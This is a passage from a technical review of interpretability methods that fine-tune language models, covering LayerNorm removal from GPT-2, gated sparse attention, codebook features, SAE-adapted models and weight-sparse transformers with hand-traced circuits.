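Suppose a sequence has four tokens with standard deviations 10, 2, 2 and 2. The target is the average excluding the first token, which is 2, so the mean squared difference is $8^2/4=16$. With $\lambda=0.1$, that adds 1.6 to the loss, which can only be reduced by shrinking the first token's vector. If the average included the first token, the target would be 4, and the penalty would also push the ordinary tokens up towards it.

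The newer method trains the model to stop making certain tokens unusual, instead of giving those tokens their own $\bar\sigma$ and withdrawing it later. The schedules for the released models have no separate steps for these exceptions. The penalty fell quickly at the start of fine-tuning, and the spikes in the main loss became smaller.

This complicates the comparison with the matched controls, because Baroni and colleagues trained those with LayerNorm but without the auxiliary loss. A difference between the two models could come from either change. The team checked this for the most obvious internal difference, the shorter first-token vectors, and found it in runs without the auxiliary loss too. A control with both LayerNorm and the auxiliary loss would separate the two effects in general, and a team making a new checkpoint could train one with little extra compute.

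The released models followed these schedules. The GPU-hours in brackets are for the matched controls.

| Model | Blocks | MLP inputs | Query/key inputs | Value inputs | Final LayerNorm | Total steps | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12 | 20–42 | 44–66 | 68–101 | 104 | 300 | 1.5 (1) |
| Medium | 24 | 20–66 | 68–114 | 116–185 | 188 | 500 | 3.5 (2.5) |
| Large | 36 | 30–170 | 174–314 | 318–528 | 534 | 600 | 8 (6.5) |
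| XL | 48 | 50–238 | 242–430 | 434–716 | 722 | 800 | 26 (14) |

In GPT-2 Small the gap between removals is two steps for the MLP and query/key inputs and three for the value inputs. In Large and XL the gaps are four and six. Each step processes a little over half a million tokens, and the run for Small used about 157 million, roughly a third of what Heimersheim's typical run used for the same model.

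XL has about 12 times as many parameters as Small but used only 2.6 times as many tokens. The abstract of *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* concludes from figures like these that the data requirement grows sublinearly with model size, which suggests that removal from larger models is feasible. Four hand-tuned schedules are weak evidence for a trend, and the team has said it didn't gather enough data to be confident of a scaling law. Large and XL also had only 66 and 78 steps to recover after the last removal, compared with 196 for Small and 312 for Medium.

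The GPU-hours are not directly comparable across all four models, because the team trained Small and Medium on hardware with 80 gigabytes of GPU memory and Large and XL on hardware with 180. The figures also cover only the final runs. Baroni and colleagues report that the search for settings that worked on Large and XL took a lot of computing, and a team moving to a new model should expect that search to take more computing than the run it publishes.

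It may also be possible to shorten the removal schedule. In some experimental runs, the team removed the MLP or query/key LayerNorms from all blocks at once, and only the value-path LayerNorms always needed gaps between removals. Heimersheim's version 2 had already removed all 12 MLP LayerNorms together successfully. The MLP and query/key removals take up 384 of the 800 steps in the XL schedule.

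The peak learning rate was $6\times10^{-4}$ for Small and Medium, $3\times10^{-4}$ for Large, and $10^{-4}$ for XL. The listed settings for Large and XL allow up to 1,200 steps, but the published checkpoints come from steps 600 and 800, so anyone repeating these runs should expect to stop them early.

### How runs fail

The loss normally jumps after a removal, but it should come back down before the next one. Removing the MLP LayerNorms caused the largest jumps, while the query/key and value removals caused only small ones. The MLP LayerNorms were removed first, when the model had adapted least, so the larger jumps don't show that the MLP inputs are the most sensitive to removal.

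The worst failures came later, from exploding gradients, in which the training updates become so large that they ruin the weights. This happened most often while the team was removing the value-path LayerNorms. Sometimes the gradients grew over several steps, and sometimes the run failed in a single step. The loss can look normal until shortly before a failure, so plotting the gradient norm alongside it is useful.

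Judging from the formulas, removal makes this more likely because FakeLN doesn't adjust to each position's standard deviation. LayerNorm divides the gradients passing back through it by $\sigma$, so positions with very long vectors receive small gradients. FakeLN divides by $\bar\sigma$ everywhere. If a position's standard deviation is ten times the average, both the gradient FakeLN passes back and the vector it passes forward are ten times larger than they would be with LayerNorm. The team attributed the failures to this mismatch between the frozen and actual standard deviations.

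A bad estimate of $\bar\sigma$ produces the same mismatch. GPT-2 XL leaves little room in GPU memory because of its size, so the team processed 18 sequences at a time and accumulated gradients over 28 such micro-batches before each update. Estimating $\bar\sigma$ from a single micro-batch caused instabilities, probably because a poorly shuffled micro-batch could contain unusual text, and the removal would then make its odd average permanent. A sliding window over recent micro-batches was not enough, but the exponential moving average solved the problem. Larger batches, a better-tuned learning rate and wider gaps between removals also helped. The procedure was still unreliable, and the team found it useful to restart failed runs from saved checkpoints.

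### What longer fine-tuning did not repair

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that the gap in loss between the LayerNorm-free models and their matched controls stayed roughly constant throughout extra training, although Baroni and colleagues had expected it to close. They concluded that LayerNorm gives a small, lasting benefit that further fine-tuning can't replace. The removal itself may instead leave the weights in a slightly worse region, which the team has also named as a possible explanation. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because all the LayerNorm-free models went through the same kind of removal.

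Heimersheim had seen a related problem in versions 4 and 5, where the training loss began to rise near the end, long after the removals and while the learning rate was falling. He couldn't explain it. This is a reason to use validation loss to decide when to stop training, rather than assume the last step gives the best checkpoint.

### Fading out every LayerNorm together

Heimersheim had briefly explored another approach, which was to blend each LayerNorm gradually into its fixed version. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, develop this into a full method called TaperNorm. For LayerNorm it computes

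$$\mathrm{TaperLN}(x;g)=\beta+g\,\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+(1-g)\,c\,\tilde\gamma\odot(x-\mu)$$

The gate $g$, shared by all layers, falls smoothly from 1, which gives ordinary LayerNorm, to 0, which leaves a fixed linear map. When the fade begins, each layer's constant $c$ is set so that the linear map matches LayerNorm as closely as possible, and $\tilde\gamma$ is copied from $\gamma$, then trained separately. For GPT-2 Small, the gate falls between steps 25 and 100 of a 300-step run, and for GPT-2 XL, between steps 50 and 700 of an 800-step run.

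Gradually removing all of GPT-2's LayerNorms together gave losses comparable to those from removing them one at a time, and the method needed no significant tuning in these experiments. So LayerNorms don't have to be removed one at a time, provided each training step changes them only slightly.

By default, Kanavalau and colleagues keep the final LayerNorm because it stops training from reducing the loss just by inflating the logits, which they call "logit chasing". With it in place, doubling the length of the last vector leaves the prediction unchanged, so length alone can't reduce the loss. Without it, a longer vector reduces the loss whenever the right token already has the highest logit. For example, if a vocabulary has two tokens, with a logit of 2 for the right token and 0 for the other, the right token has a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Doubling both logits raises the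 probability to 0.98 and cuts the loss to 0.02, though the model has learned nothing new about the text.

When they do remove the final LayerNorm, they add a penalty much like Baroni's, but its target is a fixed number recorded when the fade begins. Baroni's target is the average of the current batch, so the penalty is zero whenever all positions have the same standard deviation, however large that becomes. This may explain why the models without LayerNorm are overconfident, which the ICLR slides for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* list as an open question. Comparing the calibration of models trained with each penalty would test this directly.

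For interpretability, the default version of TaperNorm is only a partial solution, because it makes the path from one layer to the next easier to read but leaves the LayerNorm that makes direct logit attribution inexact. Removing that LayerNorm too gives a model with no normalisation, but makes training more fragile. In experiments with small models trained from scratch on simple stories, Kanavalau and colleagues excluded one run from an average because its loss was unusually high. They are partly interested in speed, and measured up to 18 per cent more tokens per second after folding away the internal normalisation layers.

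### Replacing normalisation with another function

Zhu and colleagues proposed Dynamic Tanh in 2025. It replaces normalisation in a transformer with $\tanh(\alpha x)$, applied to each entry of the vector separately, with a learned $\alpha$. According to Kanavalau and colleagues, it performs competitively with normalisation in several kinds of transformer. Later work has tried other bounded functions, such as Derf.

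Unlike LayerNorm, Dynamic Tanh computes each output entry from the matching input entry alone, so a component can't alter another's effect by writing elsewhere in the vector. But contributions to the same entry still don't add up. With $\alpha=1$, two components that each write 1 produce $\tanh 2\approx0.96$ together, but 0.76 each separately, or 1.52 in total. An analyst still can't divide the output exactly between them, and no weight matrix can absorb the function. Baroni and colleagues take Dynamic Tanh as further evidence that language models can work without LayerNorm, but they prefer a linear replacement for interpretability.

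### Beyond the original GPT-2 models

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed LayerNorm from a model the size of GPT-2 Small that had two other changes. Its attention uses sparsemax, which can set attention weights to exactly zero, and its MLPs use LeakyReLU, an activation function made of two straight lines. Somani wanted a model simple enough for an automated solver to prove statements about its circuits. Somani also tried training with a purpose-built replacement for LayerNorm, but that raised the loss considerably more than training with LayerNorm and removing it afterwards.

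A separate run of 5,000 steps removed all 25 LayerNorms, and the OpenWebText loss rose by only 0.0087 nats. That looks better than most of the GPT-2 results, but the baseline is the model before those 5,000 steps, and Somani reports no control that had the same extra training with LayerNorm in place. Such a control might well have improved, in which case removing LayerNorm increased the loss by more than the reported figure. He says the additional training may also partly explain the model's improved score on another dataset.

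Baroni and colleagues also adapted the code for Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI, and began tuning it, but ran out of time before finishing. In their ICLR slides from April 2026, they ask whether removal works "beyond GPT-2 XL (and Pythia)", which may mean that they have since made progress, but the slides include results only for the four GPT-2 models.

Most current open models use RMSNorm, and there is much less evidence that it can be removed from a pretrained model. Kanavalau and colleagues removed it successfully, but they did so gradually while training models of 1 to 30 million parameters from scratch. Fine-tuning it out of a finished model is a different task because the weights already depend on it. Otherwise, the work would be much the same as for Pythia. It would mean changing the code so that the query/key and value inputs can be frozen separately, then finding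 a learning rate and removal schedule that don't break the model. A model much larger than GPT-2 XL would also need training spread over several GPUs, which the team's single-GPU code didn't support.

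## Fine-tuning a model to use sparse attention or sparse codes

GPT-2 without LayerNorm is easier to analyse layer by layer, but its attention patterns are as dense as before. In a sequence of 64 tokens, each token can attend to itself and every earlier one, which gives 2,080 links per attention head and about 300,000 across the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. All of these links carry some information. An analyst tracing how a name at the start of a sentence affects the prediction at the end may find dozens of heads each contributing a little.

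In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) fine-tune existing models to close more than 99 per cent of the attention links between tokens. They took the method from SPARTAN, a 2025 model that learns how objects in a scene affect one another. Two other methods, codebook features and fine-tuning around a sparse autoencoder, leave the links open and act on the information that passes along them.

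### A gate on every attention link

An ordinary head gives the link from position $i$ back to position $j$ the weight

$$w_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}}$$

where $q_i$ is the query, $k_j$ is the key and $d$ is the number of entries in each (64 in GPT-2 Small). An exponential is never zero, so the weight isn't either. Penalising large weights would make many of them tiny, but information could still leak through. Draye and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by a gate $A_{ij}$ that is either 0 or 1:

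$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,w_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad P(A_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-q_i\cdot k_j}}$$

Here $v_j$ is the value vector at position $j$. The gate opens with a probability that depends on the same query and key as the weight.

Suppose a query scores 4 against one key and −4 against another. Dividing by $\sqrt{64}=8$ gives 0.5 and −0.5, and the softmax then gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The gates skip the division, so they open with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. An ordinary head would give the second key over a quarter of its attention, but the gated head almost always blocks it. Subtracting 8 from both scores would leave the softmax weights unchanged but keep both gates shut almost all the time. Fine-tuning can therefore close links without changing the softmax weights.

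Training needs gradients, but a random choice between 0 and 1 has none. The usual solution is the Gumbel-softmax trick, which uses the sampled 0 or 1 to compute the prediction and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. The expected number of open links is the sum of the gate probabilities, which is smooth, so training can reduce it directly.

The gates have no weights of their own, so the source model's weights load without conversion. Sampling disturbs the model at first, but Draye and colleagues found that their models recovered within a small number of steps, so they didn't need to add a constant inside the gate formula to start every gate open. They also considered top-k attention, which keeps the $k$ highest-scoring keys for each query. It requires choosing $k$ in advance and, unlike the gates, can't keep more links in one head than in another.

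In a gated head, the attention weights whose gates are open no longer sum to one, and the head contributes nothing if every gate is shut. An ordinary head must always put its attention somewhere, which is probably one reason so many GPT-2 heads put it on the first token. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the first token appears mainly in the first three layers and is close to zero from the sixth layer on. Gating also means that a head's value bias can no longer be moved exactly into the layer's output bias, because that requires the weights to sum to one.

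### Closing as many links as the loss allows

Penalising open links raises the question of how strong the penalty should be. Instead of choosing a strength, Draye and colleagues choose a limit $\tau$ on the cross-entropy loss and let training find the fewest links that stay within it:

$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb E\,|A_l|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal L_{\text{CE}}\le\tau$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $|A_l|$ is the number of open links in layer $l$. In practice they solve

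$$\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_\theta\Big[\sum_l\mathbb E\,|A_l|+\lambda\,(\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}-\tau)\Big]$$

by alternating two updates. One changes the model's weights to reduce the bracketed quantity, and the other changes the multiplier $\lambda$ to increase it. This approach comes from GECO, an algorithm for training a kind of image generator.

The multiplier $\lambda$ applies to the loss, not the number of links, so a lower $\lambda$ means more pressure to close links. The GPT-2 run has a loss limit of 3.50 and a listed step size of 0.1 for $\lambda$. If the loss is 3.48, a plain gradient step changes $\lambda$ by $0.1\times(3.48-3.50)=-0.002$. As $\lambda$ falls, training closes more links until the loss passes 3.50. At 3.53, $\lambda$ rises by 0.003 per step, and training reopens links to bring the loss back down. When the loss spiked around step 100,000 of a run on a larger model, the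 pressure to close links eased automatically and the model recovered.

With a loss limit $\tau$, researchers fix the loss and measure how many links remain, whereas in the work on removing LayerNorm the final loss was the result. A final loss close to $\tau$ therefore mostly confirms that the controller worked. If $\tau$ is the source model's own loss, meeting it can still hide some harm from sparsification, because ordinary fine-tuning might have lowered the loss further. A looser limit speeds up training but may harm the model.

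A limit on average loss still allows individual predictions to change, so Draye and colleagues add a distillation term, the KL divergence between the source model's predictions and the sparse model's. They found that it made training more stable and helped preserve the model's behaviour. The term doesn't compare attention patterns or activations, so the sparse model can still reach the same predictions through different internal computations. This suits their purpose because they want the computation to reorganise and don't aim to preserve the source model's circuits.

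### GPT-2 and OLMo with nearly all links closed

Draye and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 Small and to OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained all of GPT-2's weights, but for OLMo they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a correction $AB$, where $A$ and $B$ share a small dimension called the rank. They used a rank of 400, which for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns means training 3.3 million numbers instead of 16.8 million.

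| | GPT-2 Small | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | OpenWebText | Dolma |
| Sequence length (tokens) | 64 | 512 |
| Loss of source model | 3.48 | 2.24 |
| Loss limit $\tau$ | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Final loss | 3.501 | 2.287 |
| Active links | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training steps | 1,200,000 | 400,000 |
| Time on one H100 GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

GPT-2's starting loss is higher than the 3.095 that Heimersheim measured, presumably because a 64-token sequence gives the model little context to work from.

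The two percentages are hard to compare directly. Draye and colleagues don't say whether they divide by all 64 × 64 pairs of positions or by the 2,080 pairs that GPT-2 can use. For one sequence, 0.22 per cent is about 9 links per head if they divide by all 4,096 pairs, and about 4.6 if they divide by the usable pairs. Either way, an average head has far fewer links than there are tokens, so most positions receive no information through it. The same calculation for OLMo gives roughly 1,150 or 580 links per head, which is more than one for each of its 512 tokens. These are averages, and on one GPT-2 prompt several heads were almost entirely inactive while others kept regular diagonal patterns.

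The method needs a lot of training for a model this small. The listed GPT-2 settings imply about 20 billion training tokens, or four times that if each step combines four batches. Even the lower figure is more than a hundred times the number of tokens used to remove LayerNorm from the same model. The gates don't reduce the compute needed to run the finished model, because the software still calculates every attention score before applying them.

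Draye and colleagues say the sparse model largely retains the original's performance on a subset of OLMo's standard benchmarks, but they show the results in a bar chart without listing the scores. They do list scores for a preliminary experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller open model, with a context window of 8,192 tokens. They fine-tuned a dense and a sparse version on 5 billion tokens, then ran two tests of whether each could retrieve a fact buried in a long text. The dense version scored 0.918 and 0.925, and the sparse version, with about 0.4 per cent of its links active, scored 0.919 and 0.922. This comparison is fairer than the ones for GPT-2 and OLMo, which use the untouched source models, because here the dense version was fine-tuned too.

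According to the March 2026 preprint, the weights and code will be released on publication. Anyone who uses such a checkpoint will need both. The weights file would load into the standard GPT-2 software without an error, because the gates add no weights that the software could report as missing. But that software doesn't implement the gates, so it would reopen every link and run a model that nobody has evaluated.

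In their survey, Barez and colleagues list the need to fine-tune a trained language model as the main limitation of attention-sparse training. But for someone who wants a modified version of an existing model, fine-tuning is the purpose of the method. A more serious limitation is that removing attention links does not simplify the MLPs.

### Smaller circuits

Sparse attention is meant to reduce the number of components in a circuit. Without a sparsity penalty, for example, a four-layer model trained to add two-digit numbers spreads information about each digit across all the positions. With the penalty, each digit of the answer attends to the digits it needs in the first layer and, if there is a carry, to the carry in the second.

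To measure the effect in language models, Draye and colleagues used activation patching to rank components by how much they affected the model's preference for the correct answer. They then kept the highest-ranked components, froze the rest, and counted how many they had to keep to reproduce 90 per cent of that preference. They tried freezing components at zero and at an average value, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit for each model.

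The original GPT-2 needed 61 attention heads for a task that involves copying an earlier sequence, while the sparse version needed 9. Those nine heads also had cleaner patterns, with each token attending to a single earlier position at a fixed distance. This is the pattern of an induction head, a well-studied type of head that continues repeated text.

They repeated the comparison on some standard circuit-finding tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other, and has to supply the recipient's name. In the greater-than task, the model completes a range of years with a year later than the first. For OLMo, they used longer IOI sentences and a task of predicting an argument name in code documentation. Across the tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

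Some of the reduction in links is automatic, because a closed link can't be part of a circuit and the sparse GPT-2 has at most about 1,300 open links on a 64-token sequence, compared with 300,000 in the original. The reduction in heads is stronger evidence, since the penalty doesn't count heads, but a circuit with few heads can still include some that nobody can explain. The comparison also lacks a matched control, so extra training alone could account for part of a 1.4-fold difference, though it is unlikely to account for a 97-fold one.

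In another experiment, Draye and colleagues studied features instead of whole heads by training cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2. These transcoders are relatives of the SAE that replace a model's MLPs with sparse features. An attribution graph built from a transcoder shows how strongly each feature influences later features and the final prediction. Influence between features at different token positions has to pass through attention heads, and in an ordinary model it may be spread across dozens of them. The team estimated each head's share by computing the influence with and without the paths through that head.

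In ten such graphs, the sparse model required 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90 per cent of the influence. Computing the shares for one graph took minutes instead of hours, because the software can skip closed links, which contribute exactly zero.

One graph traces how GPT-2 completes a sentence asking for the opposite of "large". In the sparse model, five heads carry 80 per cent of the influence from the features for "large" to the prediction "small", compared with more than forty heads in the original model. All five read from the position of "large" and write to the last position. Their queries respond mainly to features for quoted text, and their keys to features for "opposite" and for size.

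The result depends on the transcoders, which approximate the MLPs, and on freezing LayerNorm during the calculation. It is also limited to GPT-2, because training transcoders for OLMo-7B would have taken too much compute.

### Replacing activations with entries from a codebook

Sparse attention doesn't make the value vectors easier to read, and each open attention link in GPT-2 Small still passes on a vector of 64 numbers. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) constrains the vectors themselves. It fine-tunes a model so that each attention head or MLP always outputs the sum of a few vectors, called codes, from a fixed list called a codebook.

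The codebook compares an activation $a$ with each code $c_i$ by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It keeps the set $S$ of the $k$ most similar codes and replaces the activation with their sum:

$$a\;\longrightarrow\;\sum_{i\in S}c_i,\qquad \mathrm{sim}(a,c_i)=\frac{a\cdot c_i}{|a|\,|c_i|}$$

Suppose the codes are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and the activation is $(3,1)$. Its cosine similarities to the codes are 0.95, 0.32 and 0.89. With $k=1$, the activation becomes $(1,0)$, and with $k=2$ it becomes $(2,1)$. The activation $(6,2)$ gives the same results, so the later layers produce the same output for both. Because a code is either on or off, the analyst doesn't have to decide what a weak activation means.

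A choice of 8 codes from 10,000 conveys only 91 bits, whereas a vector of 1,024 numbers at 16-bit precision can hold 16,384. The residual stream stays continuous because the codebooks apply only to what the heads and MLPs write to it.

Fine-tuning minimises the usual cross-entropy loss plus the squared distance between each activation and the codes that replace it. Codes are chosen by cosine similarity, which ignores length, so without the second term they tended to keep growing and make training unstable. That term adjusts only the codes, because letting it also adjust the activations damaged the model. Tamkin and colleagues also found that codebooks worked better with a LayerNorm before each one, so a codebook model has more of the LayerNorms that Heimersheim set out to remove.

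They trained two language models with codebooks, a 21-million-parameter model on children's stories and Pythia-410M on Wikipedia articles. The table compares their losses with those of controls fine-tuned without codebooks.

| Model | No codebooks | Attention codebooks, $k=8$ | MLP codebooks, $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer stories model | 1.57 | 1.66 | 1.57 |
| Pythia-410M | 2.41 | 2.74 | 3.03 |

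The stories model had a loss of 1.82 before fine-tuning, so without the control its attention codebooks would look like an improvement. Attention codebooks raise the larger model's loss much more. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters reached 2.72 after the same kind of fine-tuning, so the increase is about the same as from replacing the larger model with one less than half its size. Raising $k$ to 64 lowered the loss to 2.55, but each head then uses eight times as many codes per token. Tamkin and colleagues analysed the version with $k=8$.

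They tested whether the codes control the model by switching them on. To find codes for a topic, they looked for ones that were active on more than half of the tokens in a text, then checked by eye what those texts had in common. Replacing one of the eight active codes in each relevant head with a code for video games raised the share of generated texts that mentioned video games from 2.5 to 55 per cent, and replacing all eight raised it to 75 per cent. For football, the share rose from 7.5 per cent to 47.5 per cent with one code replaced and 95 per cent with all eight. They counted mentions with a simple word search, which accepted words such as "player" and "league" as mentions of football. The steered stories from the smaller model were often incoherent, though mostly grammatical.

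A stricter test used artificial data in which the correct features are known. A machine with 100 states moved at random from each state to one of ten others, and a small transformer learned to predict the sequence of states digit by digit. With $k=1$, the transformer developed codes for individual states. When one of these codes was active, the machine was in the corresponding state 97.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best single neurons. Replacing the codes in the MLP layers with those for another state shifted the transformer's predictions almost entirely to that state. Replacing them in only one MLP layer had a much smaller effect, so the information is spread over several layers.

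The model in that test was considerably worse than the original at the task. Its loss rose only from 1.179 to 1.269, but the share of valid moves in the sequences it generated fell from 96.8 to 63.7 per cent. Raising $k$ to 128 brought the share back to 95.8 per cent. But the model's vectors have only 128 entries, so each codebook then activates as many codes as there are numbers to explain.

As with other features, a single code can stand for several things, especially in later layers, and many codes never activate. One code for fighting was active on "the" before "quarrel" but not on "quarrel" itself.

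Tamkin and colleagues released their code and models. They acknowledge that codebook training means interpreting a new network rather than the original. The codebooks also run as part of that network, which slowed text generation by 35 to 69 per cent, depending on the model's size and whether a fast search library looked up the codes.

### Fitting the model to a sparse autoencoder, or the autoencoder to the model

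An SAE also expresses an activation as a few active features, but researchers normally train it on a frozen model, so the model never learns to work with the imperfect reconstruction. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) instead freeze the SAE and train LoRA corrections to the model. The training minimises the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the SAE inserted and the original model's predictions without it.

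Most of their tests used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. After fine-tuning on 15 million tokens, the corrections removed between 30 and 55 per cent of the loss that the SAE added. For instance, if an SAE raised a model's loss from 2.50 to 2.60, the corrections would lower it to between 2.545 and 2.57. Training corrections only in the layer right after the SAE gave 88 per cent of the improvement from training them in all the later layers. The loss fell on average but rose on 37 per cent of tokens.

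The gains were larger with several SAEs at once, a setup researchers need to trace how features in one layer affect features in another. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, the adaptation reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats. Chen and colleagues haven't yet shown that the circuits found this way are more accurate.

Adapting the model didn't make the features easier to understand. When another language model judged how well descriptions of the features matched their activity, the score was 0.830 with the adaptation and 0.832 without it. The adapted model did somewhat better on tests of removing or detecting a concept through the features. Its activations after the SAE were also slightly closer to the original model's than they were without the adaptation, which suggests that fine-tuning did not match the original predictions by computing them in a very different way.

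Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, gets a similar improvement without altering the model. SAE training normally minimises only the squared error of the reconstruction, which treats every part of the activation as equally important. For the last 25 million training tokens, Karvonen adds the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE:

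$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12\,\big(\mathrm{MSE}+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big),\qquad \alpha=\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The factor $\alpha$ is recomputed for every batch to make the two terms equal. If the squared error is 2 and the divergence is 0.01, $\alpha$ is 200 and the total is still 2, so any sparsity penalty chosen for the earlier training keeps its relative strength. With the KL term alone, the predictions matched just as well but the reconstruction got much worse, because different activations can lead to the same output.

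This short fine-tuning removed between 20 and 50 per cent of the added loss. In a comparison on Gemma-2-2B, it did slightly better than LoRA corrections in all layers and clearly better than LoRA corrections only in the layers after the SAE. The comparison used one SAE and rank-16 corrections. Chen and colleagues had found that higher ranks reliably lowered the loss, so adapting the model may work better than this comparison suggests.

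Karvonen also tried other small repairs, such as adding a low-rank layer after the SAE. Each helped, but applying one to an already fine-tuned SAE brought almost no further gain. The repairs probably all correct the same error, and it must be a simple one, because a rank-2 correction to the SAE's own weights achieved more than half of the improvement. As with the adapted models, a lower loss didn't consistently mean better features. For older ReLU SAEs, some interpretability scores rose substantially while others fell.

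### Running the model without the added part

The three alterations differ in what they make sparse and in how much the altered model depends on the part that was added.

| Alteration | What is sparse | If a user leaves out the added part |
|---|---|---|
| Gated attention | Links between token positions | Every closed link reopens; no published test |
| Codebooks | Outputs of attention heads or MLPs | Later layers receive vectors they were not trained on; no published test |
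| LoRA around an SAE | The SAE's features only | The model runs normally, with scores close to the original's |

Chen and colleagues tested the adapted Gemma models without the SAE. On the exam benchmark MMLU, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 50.0 per cent, compared with 49.3 for the original. They conclude that the adaptation does not harm general capabilities, but the 9-billion-parameter model's score fell from 70.0 to 68.8, more than chance would suggest given the standard errors of 0.4.

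An analyst gains little from being able to run the adapted model without the SAE, because all the sparsity is in the SAE and the model alone is dense. Someone who wants a dense model can also remove the LoRA corrections, which recovers the source model exactly.

Karvonen's result leaves little reason to alter a model for use with SAEs, since adjusting the SAE works about as well and every finding still concerns the original weights. Codebooks work much less well if the model is left unchanged. When Tamkin and colleagues froze Pythia-410M and trained only the codebooks, the model predicted 31 per cent of tokens correctly, compared with 46 per cent when its weights could adapt. For attention, the equivalent is to leave the model unchanged and keep only its most important links during the analysis. The circuit experiments did this with the original GPT-2 and OLMo, which needed up to 97 times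 as many links as their sparse versions to reproduce the same share of their behaviour.

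## Training a weight-sparse companion linked to the original

Another way to leave the source model unchanged is to train a second, more readable model alongside it, together with maps that translate between the two models' activations. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), listed as an ICML 2026 poster. They devote most of the paper to the readable model, a transformer with nearly all its weights set to zero. They give much less space to linking it to an existing model, and they call those results preliminary.

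### Forcing most weights to zero

Each MLP neuron in GPT-2 Small reads all 768 entries of the residual stream, so explaining what one neuron responds to means accounting for 768 weights. If all but a few of those weights were zero, an analyst could list the neuron's inputs. Gao and colleagues also expected sparsity to make a model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

To enforce sparsity, the training code keeps the largest weights in each matrix after every optimiser step, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix holds the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and −0.7 and may keep two, it becomes 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. The next step still computes an update for all four, so a zeroed weight can return if its update makes it larger in magnitude than one of the weights that were kept. Every matrix, including the token embeddings, keeps the same fraction of its weights. In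 the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

Training starts with a dense model and steadily tightens the limit on nonzero weights over the first half of the run, or the first 80 per cent for the largest and sparsest models. The learning rate includes a factor of $1/\sqrt{L_0}$, where $L_0$ is the number of nonzero weights, so the factor grows as the model becomes sparser. Without it, the gradual tightening brought no benefit. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient at each update, was essential for stability.

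The rest of the design resembles GPT-2, with some changes to make the models easier to interpret. At each point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, only the largest quarter of the values pass through. The models use RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm, whose centring would make zeros in the stream nonzero. A dense lookup table adds a score for each possible next token based on the current token alone, so the sparse weights don't need to store common token pairs.

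The training data is Python code that two other OpenAI models generated. About 10 billion tokens are deliberately simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion are closer to ordinary code. So the circuits come from small models trained on a narrow kind of text, not from a general language model like GPT-2.

### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that can still do it. The network's nodes are individual neurons, individual entries of an attention head's query, key or value vectors, and individual entries that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes.

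The search gives every node a switch, and training adjusts the switches while the model's weights stay fixed. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training data. The search minimises the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on. A smooth approximation supplies the gradients, as with the gates in sparse attention. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15 nats, or a geometric mean probability of 86 per cent for the right answer. The results depend heavily on the search's settings, so the team ran it 256 times for each combination of model and task.

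One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow in full:

1. The embedding of the opening token writes to the residual stream, using different entries for a double and a single quotation mark.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP read those entries. One is positive for either kind of mark, which makes it a quote detector. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
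3. Much later, in attention layer 10, one head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
4. The head copies the type to the last position. A positive value raises the logit for a closing double mark, and a negative value raises the one for a single mark.

Treating the query as constant is a slight simplification. Holding it constant across all the training data raised the loss by 0.000026 nats, compared with 0.000147 for removing it. This circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's two channels to the rest of the network, so these neurons and channels presumably do something else in other code. The circuit comes from an older model whose training differed somewhat from the paper's description, according to *Circuit Sparsity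 Visualizer and Models*, OpenAI's instructions for the released files.

The team interpreted this circuit and two others by hand, each in about a day, after choosing them for their apparent simplicity. One of the others determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens, and a later head tests whether the average passes a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 50 tokens they give only 0.04. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as flat, and it did. An unmatched bracket in a comment caused the opposite error.

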